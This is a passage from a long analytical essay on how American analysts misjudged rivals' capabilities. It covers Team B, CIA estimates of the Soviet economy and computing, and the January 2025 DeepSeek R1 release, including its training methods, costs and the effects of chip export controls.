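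The site turned out to be for testing nuclear rocket engines, which produce thrust by heating hydrogen in a reactor and expelling it. This work also requires thick shielding, a remote location and large, strong gas vessels. The possibility should have been familiar, since the United States had tested the same kind of engine in Nevada until the early 1970s.

Soviet secrecy left the building unexplained, and Keegan asked whether it fitted a beam weapon without giving enough weight to how well it fitted other uses. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an unexplained building on a nuclear range is a beam-weapon site, and that thick walls and steel spheres are three times as likely at such a site as at any other secret facility. Seeing those features should raise the chance to only about 14 per cent, so a beam weapon would still be unlikely. They would have to be 19 times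 as likely at a beam-weapon site to raise it to 50 per cent.

### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders point to the forecasts of the 1960s. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued in 1978 that the agencies had been wrong in the same direction for ten years. They had predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the American missile force, then that the Soviets would not exceed it by much, and then that the Soviets would not seek decisive superiority. Repeated errors in one direction suggest a faulty assumption more than bad luck, and the people who held the assumption were poorly placed to find it. Wallop also criticised his own committee for judging the exercise without asking which side had been right about the Soviet Union.

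Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B against the charge of bias. He wrote that an outside team in 1962 might sensibly have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap, and that a team meant to explain why estimates had been too low could likewise consist of people who had thought them too low. The National Institute for Public Policy, a research organisation, reprinted excerpts from the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) in 2025. The institute credits the team with exposing mirror-imaging and other faults that it believes still distort American assessments.

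This is a good argument for holding an exercise of this kind, and CIA reviewers had conceded much of the historical criticism in February 1976, before Team B existed. But the argument depends on the old error continuing, and by 1976 it had reversed, so Team B was pressing for higher estimates when the existing ones were already too high. A later CIA review, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989), also in Garthoff's collection, found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 the agencies expected them to replace more than 90 per cent of their long-range missiles and bombers by 1985, but they replaced less than 60 per cent. Of 17 new weapons that the agencies had forecast since 1970, ten entered service later than predicted and only one earlier.

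The reviewers traced part of the new error to the old one. Analysts had based their forecasts of missile deployment on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, but the Soviets never came near that rate again. Forecasts of launcher numbers improved in the 1970s, mainly because the 1972 arms agreement capped launchers and the agencies correctly assumed that the Soviets would respect the cap. Forecasts of total warheads also looked good for a few years, partly because two mistakes cancelled out. The agencies had expected too few warheads on each submarine missile and too many new missiles.

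The reviewers recommended that the agencies compare each new forecast with all those from the previous ten years. Analysts had been comparing each forecast only with the one before and making small adjustments, which could hide that they had been wrong in the same direction for a decade.

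## Estimates of the Soviet economy and Soviet computing

Forecasts of Soviet weapons depended partly on estimates of what the Soviet economy could afford and how advanced its technology was, and American analysts overestimated both at times. CIA economists tracked the slowdown in Soviet growth fairly well but thought the economy was larger than it was. In the early 1960s, some CIA analysts and White House officials also feared that a national computer network, which the Soviet Union never built, would make the Soviet economy so efficient that the West could not compete.

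### Valuing output without market prices

Economists usually measure a country's total output, its gross national product (GNP), by adding up goods and services at market prices. Soviet planners set prices, often with little regard to cost, and the government published few reliable totals. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on the agency's Soviet work, analysts began in the 1950s to construct their own accounts from statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers, using a method pioneered by the economist Abram Bergson and his colleagues at Columbia, Harvard and RAND. They adjusted official prices to reflect the cost of labour and capital, then used the adjusted prices to value each sector's output for one year. They estimated how much each sector had grown from physical data, such as tons of steel or grain.

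They could not do this for defence, because the Soviet government hid most of its military spending. Instead they used the "building-block method", which meant listing everything the armed forces had or did, including divisions, ships, missiles and hours of flying, then pricing each item and adding up the results. Satellites and other intelligence supplied most of the quantities. To get a total in dollars, analysts estimated what each item would cost in the United States. To get a total in roubles, they used the few Soviet military prices they knew to convert the remaining dollar prices. The former CIA economist James Noren notes in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance* that the agency needed these military figures for its work on GNP as a whole.

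Comparisons of the two economies also depend on whose prices an economist uses. Suppose the United States makes 100 units of food and 100 of electronics, and the Soviet Union makes 80 of food and 20 of electronics. If American prices are $2 for food and $1 for electronics, Soviet output is worth $180 against $300, or 60 per cent. If Soviet prices are one rouble for food and three for electronics, the same output is worth 140 roubles against 400, or 35 per cent. Each country tends to make more of what it can make cheaply, so each economy looks larger at the other's prices. The CIA calculated both percentages and took their geometric mean, about 46 per cent in this example.

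The CIA used this method to estimate Soviet output at about 60 per cent of American output in the mid-1970s and a little over half in the 1980s. Soviet statisticians claimed about two-thirds. The economic historian Angus Maddison later reconstructed both countries' output at a common set of international prices, and his figures give 43 per cent in 1973 and 34 per cent in 1990. If he is right, the CIA's figure for the mid-1970s was roughly 40 per cent too high.

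Poor quality explains part of the difference. Analysts allowed for some known defects in Soviet goods, but they struggled to value a tractor that kept breaking down or a coat that nobody wanted. Secrecy added to this difficulty but was not its main cause. Even an economist with full access to Soviet records would have had to decide what such goods were worth, and experts still disagreed about this after the archives opened.

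### The defence estimate of 1976

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet GNP from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. It did so because new information showed that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than analysts had assumed, not because it had found large forces it had previously missed.

The building-block method estimates defence's share of GNP by multiplying the quantity of military goods by their price and dividing by GNP. Analysts had already counted most of the weapons by satellite, and that count hardly changed. When they roughly doubled their estimate of the price, the estimated share therefore roughly doubled too. This meant that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had believed, since the same forces were taking about twice as much of the country's output.

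Team B cited the revision as evidence of a more determined Soviet military effort. That was a fair inference about priorities, since Soviet leaders were evidently willing to pay more for their forces than analysts had thought. But the revision was no reason to raise the estimate of those forces, and it suggested that the leaders would find them harder to sustain.

Overestimating the Soviet economy also hid some of this strain. Suppose the two countries spend the same amount on defence, equal to 6 per cent of American output. That amount is 10 per cent of Soviet output if the Soviet economy is 60 per cent as large as the American one, but 14 per cent if it is only 43 per cent as large.

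The dollar figures had a different fault. Analysts priced Soviet conscripts at American military pay, so Soviet defence spending appeared to rise whenever Congress gave American soldiers a raise. The economist Franklyn Holzman, a persistent critic, argued that this exaggerated the Soviet effort. An army that pays its conscripts almost nothing will use a lot of them, and pricing them at American wages makes it look very expensive.

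### Critics and defenders of the CIA's economists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, critics accused the CIA of missing the country's decline. The best known was Senator Moynihan, who had defended Team B in 1978. The Swedish economist Anders Åslund argued that the agency had greatly overstated Soviet national income. A section of a CIA monograph, *The Tyrannical Numbers*, responds that the dispute over GNP should not settle the question and that readers should compare all of the agency's reporting with what happened.

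The CIA's reporting on Soviet growth holds up well. The agency estimated that Soviet GNP grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and only about 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s, and Maddison relied heavily on its growth rates for his own reconstruction. In 1991 the House intelligence committee asked a group of outside economists to review the agency's work. Their report, which the CIA quotes in its defence, criticised the scale the agency had used to compare the two economies but approved of most of its reports on the course of Soviet GNP up to 1988.

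The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that the charge that the CIA had failed survived partly because its intelligence was secret for years, and partly because critics did not read it after its release. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), the historian Marc Trachtenberg also concludes that Western economists had recognised the seriousness of Soviet economic problems long before the collapse.

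The critics are right about the size of the Soviet economy and the defenders are right about its direction, but neither point shows that the agency should have predicted the collapse. Many countries have slow growth for decades, and the Soviet Union might have lasted longer with it if Gorbachev had not loosened political control while trying to reform the economy.

### A computer network for the planned economy

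Fear of Soviet computing began while the Soviet economy still seemed to be growing fast. In 1959 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told Congress that it was growing about twice as fast as the American economy. If an economy 45 per cent as large as its rival grows at 6 per cent a year and the rival grows at 3, it catches up in about 28 years. Computers might shorten that time if they could work out what millions of enterprises should make and who should receive it, which was the planners' main problem.

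Soviet scientists proposed using computers to manage the economy under the name of cybernetics, a term the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had introduced in 1948 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch writes that the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s and embraced it after Stalin's death. In October 1961 the Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which proposed regional computer centres to process economic data and a national network linking them. The Communist Party's new programme also promised wide use of computers in industry and planning.

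Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, had already suggested that the armed forces and civilian planners share a network. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* says its computers would have handled economic problems in peacetime and military ones in war. From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov promoted a larger plan, later known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. It would have had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, all connected by telephone lines.

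### The alarm in Washington

The CIA set up a special group on Soviet cybernetics under the analyst John J. Ford. On 15 October 1962, Ford briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at McNamara's house, until news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later, he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject.

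Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy on 20 October. He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a new production technology in which "self-teaching computers" managed whole groups of industries. If the United States kept neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have a panel of experts compare the two countries' work.

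The panel included the economist Kenneth Arrow and drew on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Arrow had already told a White House economist that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than American corporations were doing in their own operations, and that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of data the Soviets were collecting. Simon recalled that the experts had dismissed the CIA's paper as "a fairy story". He joked that they had been too honest, since a frightening report would have brought American artificial intelligence research all the money it could use. The experts thus stood to gain from raising the alarm, as the Air Force had with Soviet bombers, but they did not do so.

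The panel stopped work after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, but the CIA's cybernetics analysts continued. In February 1964 the agency sent a secret report on the Soviet plans to about a hundred officials. The same year RAND published *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964), a survey meant for officials and the armed forces as well as researchers. As late as 1967 an Air Force commander warned that a command centre in Moscow might one day impose its computerised system on the United States.

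Washington never started a crash programme to match the Soviet one, but ARPA spent generously on computing and artificial intelligence from 1963. In 1969 it launched the ARPANET, from which the internet developed. Some scientists moved between ARPA's circle and Wiesner's, so the scare may have contributed to this funding. But J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office, had his own reasons for it. He had written about networks of shared computers in 1960, and he thought military commanders needed interactive computers. Gerovitch's evidence shows that the alarm and the funding overlapped, but not that one caused the other. He also quotes the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who remembered American officials neglecting research labelled "cybernetics".

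### What the Soviet Union built

Ford's group relied heavily on what Soviet scientists wrote about their intentions. In one 1964 report, it suggested that architects were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of the economic network, on a site already chosen. Gerovitch found that the institute responsible for the project, founded in 1963, was working in a few rooms without a computer. Its building was not ready until the mid-1970s. In 1967 it received its first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and installed it in a local high school. Its first network linked that machine to one in Leningrad.

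CIA analysts sometimes noticed that their evidence was weak. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported more than 100 new computer centres and suggested that some might join several thousand others in a national network. But it also said that the network was at an "early stage" of research, and it quoted the impression of American visitors to a Soviet conference that most computer control of Soviet industry was still being planned or was in limited use. The centres did exist, but they rarely had more than one computer and were not connected to each other.

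The agency made a similar leap about research on artificial intelligence. In a July 1964 report based chiefly on published Soviet papers, the CIA (1964) judged Soviet research "about as advanced" as American work and likely to progress at least as fast. The papers showed that Soviet mathematicians were doing original work on pattern recognition. But the analysts also predicted that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once the theory was ready. The papers could not support this prediction because they contained little about whether Soviet factories could mass-produce reliable electronics.

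Unlike Khrushchev's boast about missile production, which was a deliberate falsehood, most of the Soviet cybernetics literature was sincere. Its writers wanted their government to adopt their ideas, so they described the benefits confidently and played down the obstacles. American readers mistook this advocacy for official policy and concluded that the network would be built. Many proposals also fail in democracies, but outsiders can usually follow the budget debates in which they fail. Foreigners could read the Soviet proposals but had little access to the arguments that defeated them.

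### Why the ministries blocked it

Those arguments were mostly about money and control. Army officers did not want to share their computers with civilians, and Kitov's proposal failed. When the institute's economists later asked the Ministry of Defence to open its own network to them, the ministry replied that it already got all the money it wanted, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

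A network that gave central planners accurate data would have threatened officials who controlled information about their own enterprises. These officials delayed the reform through repeated reviews and reorganisations. According to *The Soviet InterNyet* (Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development), Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. The Politburo refused the full programme and approved only separate computer systems for individual ministries and enterprises.

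In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames the Soviet failure to build a nationwide civilian computer network on unregulated competition between institutions, and contrasts this with the state subsidies and cooperation between researchers that produced the ARPANET. *The Soviet Internet*, a conference paper (Peters, 2016), rejects technical backwardness as the explanation because the Soviet armed forces had working networks. Those networks show that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but not that they could have connected thousands of civilian offices, which would have needed far more computers than the country had.

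### How far behind Soviet computing was

The Soviet Union revealed the BESM-6 computer in 1965. It could perform up to a million operations a second, and CIA analysts rightly called it a marked advance. But they noted that its input and output equipment only matched American equipment that had been available for six years. They attributed Soviet weakness in computing to problems in manufacturing rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

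Later evidence supported them. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of computing, reports that the Soviet Union built only about 350 BESM-6 machines over the next 20 years. It also cites a January 1970 count of 5,500 computers in use in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States.

A lag in years is the time between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it. The table shows this lag for three kinds of evidence. The United States had about 5,500 computers around 1960. In 1965, IBM delivered its first System/360 computers, which Soviet engineers later copied.

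| Level reached | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output equipment of the BESM-6 | About 1959 | 1965 | 6 years |
| Computers of the System/360 type | 1965 | About 1972 | 7 years |
| About 5,500 computers in use | About 1960 | 1970 | 10 years |

Western estimates in the 1970s and 1980s mostly put Soviet computing about five to ten years behind that of the United States, with longer lags for the most powerful machines. The gap looked smaller when measured by each country's best computer than by the number in use, because a Soviet laboratory could build one good machine long before industry could supply thousands.

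In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing its own main line of computers. This gave Soviet users access to a large stock of Western software and reduced the incompatibility between rival Soviet designs. But Soviet engineers could not start copying a machine until IBM had designed it, and by the time their versions reached customers, IBM had begun selling the System/360's successor.

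## DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released an AI model called R1. It performed nearly as well as o1, a model for mathematics, programming and similar problems that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier. On 27 January American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, and commentators began to speak of a new Sputnik. R1 was an open-weight model: DeepSeek had published its trained parameters so that outsiders could run and test it. In 2024 the company had also published most of the methods behind R1.

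### American views of Chinese AI before 2025

Americans had overestimated Chinese AI before they underestimated it. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, told Vanian this was exaggerated. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on policy, warned in its *Final Report Executive Summary* that China could overtake the United States within ten years "if current trends do not change". The commission also called China an AI "peer in many areas" (The Washington Times, 2021). That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer in protest at its slowness, declared the contest "already over" (BusinessLIVE, *China heading for global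 dominance in key emerging technologies*, 2021).

Chaillan was wrong, since Chinese companies were still following American ones in 2025. The commission's forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional and ran to 2031.

Some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) lists executives of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon among its members. All three companies sell computing to the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and that the department's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. As with the Air Force and the missile gap, this shows who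 benefited from a high estimate but not that anyone made it in bad faith.

Opinion shifted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Chinese companies struggled to match it. In a June *Foreign Affairs* article, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote that China trailed "years, not months" behind in language models. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. They pointed out that WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model that *Forbes* had admired for its size, combined several models, which inflated its parameter count. Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples. Of the 20 Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia.

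Toner and her co-authors argued that fear of China was no reason to leave American AI unregulated, and they cited the bomber and missile gaps as warnings against overestimating a rival. But the United States also underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than expected, and built more missiles in the 1960s than forecast. Cold War history gives good reason to check an estimate, but it can't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

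Three months later, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was far from a science and technology superpower. He was judging China by how widely it put inventions to use, and R1's release did not show he was wrong about that.

Business leaders were still describing a long lag in 2024. In April, Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, put it at two years (Le, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). On 7 May, Eric Schmidt said the United States was probably two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). By November he was telling a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He thought Chinese firms had matched American hardware with powerful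 chips of their own, but DeepSeek was training its models on Nvidia chips.

Release dates give a rough test of these figures. V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, appeared in December 2024 and performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. DeepSeek's capability lag was therefore seven months for V3, and it was four months for R1, measured against o1. American companies have working models before they release them, so the true lags were somewhat longer, but still far less than two or three years. Schmidt had thus gone from a large underestimate to an overestimate in about six months.

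The 2023 judgement of "two or three years" was more accurate, though slightly too long. The best American model at that time was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and V3 surpassed it 21 months later.

### What DeepSeek published in 2024

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and spun off the company in May 2023. Over the following year and a half, its researchers described much of their work in public:

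- In January 2024 they published a paper on their version of the "mixture-of-experts" design, which they later used in V3. On this evidence, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's design was no "out-of-the-blue breakthrough".
- In February they introduced the training method behind R1 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).
- On 7 May, the day Schmidt spoke of an eternity, they released an open-weight model called V2. It ranked fifth of the 54 models then tracked in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)*.
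- In August the company's engineers described their cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024).
- In December they released V3 with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which contained the cost figure that alarmed investors a month later. They also mentioned that they had improved V3 with the help of a reasoning model from the "DeepSeek-R1 series".

Specialists noticed DeepSeek's V2 model. A week after it came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, called it "a really good model" in his newsletter and wrote that the paper showed a team with a deep grasp of what training ambitious models requires (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 372*). The research firm SemiAnalysis named DeepSeek alongside Google and Meta in the subtitle of *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (Patel and Nishball, 2024).

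Inattention therefore explains the panic of January 2025 much better than secrecy does, but it explains the forecasts of early 2024 less well. V2 was about level with Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and still behind the best American models, so someone who read the paper in May could reasonably have concluded that DeepSeek was talented but well behind. WuDao and Ernie Bot had also given readers reason to discount Chinese announcements, though anyone could test V2, unlike Ernie Bot. The decisive evidence was V3, which came out less than four weeks before R1.

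DeepSeek published its finished product, whereas the Soviet physics journals that American analysts overlooked before the 1949 bomb test had revealed only what physicists knew by 1940.

### How V3 and R1 work

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 per cent, for any one token. Its design, called a mixture of experts, splits parts of the model into many small networks. For each token, a routing function scores these experts and activates the few with the highest scores, along with a shared expert that handles every token. The experts specialise in patterns that emerge during training, which may not correspond to human subjects such as law or chemistry.

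This design saves computation only if the work is spread evenly. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Engineers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones after each training step. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much their output counts.

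V3 also needs less memory to run. As a model generates text, it stores information about all the earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. V3 compresses this information, using a technique DeepSeek had introduced with V2. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the saving at about 93 per cent. The engineers also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. They arranged for chips to exchange data while calculating, which mattered because their chip, the Nvidia H800, was a version made for China with slower connections between chips.

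R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning, which here means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The first stage used questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical solution or coding tasks with tests. For each question, the model produced 16 answers, and the program gave each a reward. The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer with the others by calculating

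*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is the answer's reward, *m* is the average reward of the group and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps that led to positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be, and using the group's average instead saves that expense.

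If all 16 answers are wrong, they are all equally bad and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason V3 was the harder part of the achievement.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this stage alone, without human examples of reasoning, raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's answers also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1 itself, the researchers first trained V3 on thousands of readable examples, then alternated this kind of reinforcement with ordinary training on a wider range of tasks.

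### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's report on V3 included a short table of costs, based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustment | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
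| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The company used 2,048 chips, so the main stage took about 54 days.

Outsiders could check whether these hours were plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million GPU hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. This is about a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, an ordinary rate for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed method and predicts 2.5 million hours. The reported hours are therefore enough to explain V3 without assuming a larger, hidden run.

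The total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's researchers wrote directly below the table that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries, the reasoning training for R1 and the cost of serving users. It uses an hourly price in place of the cost of owning chips, and counts only the hours the run used. A company that owns 10,000 chips has to pay for all of them, including those used to test ideas that fail.

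Many commentators nevertheless compared $5.6 million with everything American companies were spending on AI. A fairer comparison is with the training run of a similar American model. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, in the tens of millions of dollars. They also cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of four to ten each year. If an American model cost $30 million in June, an equally good one should have cost between about $9 million and $15 million by December. V3 was cheaper than that, which makes it impressive engineering, but it was roughly in line with a trend American companies already knew about.

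### What DeepSeek kept private

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the more capable H100s. They estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, an interview two weeks later, Goodrich (2025) cited outside estimates of about $100 million for the new model, including engineering and other accumulated costs. These figures are compatible because Patel and colleagues' estimates cover the whole fleet of chips, the $100 million covers the development of one model, and the $5.576 million covers a single training run.

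The estimate of 50,000 chips deserves caution because the analysts did not publicly show how they reached it. They also wrongly asserted that DeepSeek had left the computing figure out of the original R1 paper because it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to. A later version of the paper reports 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, on 512 chips. That is about 5 per cent of the V3 total and a quarter of the chips that DeepSeek had already disclosed using. The figure again excludes earlier experiments, but it does not support the idea that the company was hiding a huge run.

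The company's relations with the Chinese government were also unclear. Three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at about the same time, just before the Lunar New Year, and in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* the analyst Yasir Atalan thought the government had probably orchestrated the releases. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because companies also have ordinary reasons to finish work before a long holiday. Goodrich considered DeepSeek an outlier with no strong links to the state. He noted that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, which shows that the government was interested in DeepSeek but doesn't show that it directed the company.

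| Subject | What DeepSeek made public | What outsiders had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Weights of V2, V3 and R1 | Very little |
| Methods | Papers on design and training | Most of the training data |
| Computing for training | V3's final run in December 2024, R1's in a later version of its paper | Earlier experiments and failed runs |
| Chips | 10,000 A100s, and the 2,048 H800s used for V3 | The total stock |
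| Spending | $5.576 million for V3's final run | The company's total costs |
| The state | Almost nothing | Funding, influence and direction |

In 1961, Sherman Kent was similarly confident about how the Soviet missile worked but unsure how many there were. Outsiders could inspect DeepSeek's models far more closely than Americans could inspect the missile. DeepSeek's chips, which limit how many experiments the company can run and how many users it can serve, were about as hard to count as Soviet factory output. But Americans in January 2025 were mainly surprised by what the models could do, which they could have checked.

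### The market fall and the Sputnik comparison

Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent on 27 January. In RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. He suggests that shares fell because investors concluded that competitive models needed less computing than they had assumed and that American companies faced stronger Chinese competition.

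The second conclusion was sound, but the first did not follow, because a company that can train a model more cheaply can also spend the same money on a better one. Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans, and within days Patel and colleagues reported higher rental prices for Nvidia's chips. Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that share prices partly recovered that week.

The timing of the fall is also odd. The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. In the meantime DeepSeek's free app had spread quickly, which may have made the news hard to ignore. Patel and colleagues noted that Google had released a comparable reasoning model a month before R1, and charged less for it, without causing a similar stir. They suspected that R1 drew more attention partly because Google had marketed its model poorly and partly because R1 was "a Chinese surprise".

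Many people called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Atalan disagreed because DeepSeek relied on American chips and drew on American research, whereas the Soviets had built Sputnik largely on their own. He also thought that AI was a continuing competition that no single launch could settle, though a later Chinese advance might deserve the name. Roberts objected that China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1957, was not ahead. He thought a real Sputnik moment might come if Chinese companies proved better at using AI across the economy, or if a different approach to AI, such as one modelled on the brain, succeeded first in China.

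These objections are right about the technology, but the comparison describes the American reaction better than its critics allow. In both cases, specialists had used public evidence to anticipate the achievement, most other people had not expected it, and many then inferred more than the event could show. Sputnik proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not that they had hundreds of missiles. Likewise, R1 proved that DeepSeek could build a strong reasoning model, but left open whether the company could serve it to users worldwide. Soon after the release, DeepSeek had to stop accepting new accounts. It blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thought it had more likely run short of chips.

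The main difference from Sputnik is that American engineers could examine R1 itself. American companies could adopt DeepSeek's methods as soon as they had read about them, whereas the United States had to wait until 1958 for its own rocket to reach orbit.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply by slowing its connections to other chips but not its calculations, and Chinese companies could legally buy it until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before the restrictions began.

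Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the experts Froman consulted, described two camps. The "downplayers" believed that DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, and that controls would hurt it more as models needed more computing. The "hypers" believed that DeepSeek had either evaded the controls or innovated around them, and that the controls were therefore a mistake.

DeepSeek would not have needed a secret supply of chips to train V3 as it described, since 2,048 legally sold H800s were enough. The legality of those chips also weakens the case that R1 proved the export controls a failure, because R1 was developed with chips sold through a loophole in the rules. Goodrich argued that if Washington had closed the loophole sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use its older A100s and would have taken longer. According to RUSI, DeepSeek's founder named access to chips as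 the company's biggest challenge.

The estimate of 10,000 H100s suggests otherwise. The 2022 rules covered that chip, so if the estimate is right, DeepSeek either obtained H100s despite the controls or used them outside China. Nobody outside the company could settle this in early 2025.

A better argument against the controls is that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. Sebastian Elbaum, another of Froman's experts, attributed some of DeepSeek's gains to its lack of the best hardware, particularly the low-level programming it used to work around the H800's slow connections. Kat Duffy worried that American pressure could make China the leader in cheap AI, which many countries want more than the most powerful models. But efficient methods spread quickly once published, and a company with more chips can then use them on a larger scale. The controls probably slowed DeepSeek and led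 it to develop some useful habits, but the evidence of January 2025 is too limited to tell which effect was larger.

The episode does show that people had expected the controls to work sooner than they could. Schmidt admitted in November 2024 that he and other experts had believed they could hold China back by limiting hardware, "and it worked for a while". A ban on new sales leaves existing chips in use for years, so it takes time to affect a rival's best model. Anyone who took the announcement of the controls as evidence that China was behind was relying on an effect that had barely begun.

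### Lessons for American intelligence

Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* discusses the reasons, but concedes that outsiders can know little about what the agencies had seen. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. If they recognised its importance, word seems not to have reached policymakers.

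The article cites clues from as far back as 2023, including admiring profiles in the Chinese press, a large new office, and generous subsidies for computing in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Most of these are more impressive in hindsight, since plenty of Chinese startups had good press and large offices, and the subsidies were open to any developer in the city. V2's test results would have narrowed the search much further, because only a few companies in the world could produce a model that good.

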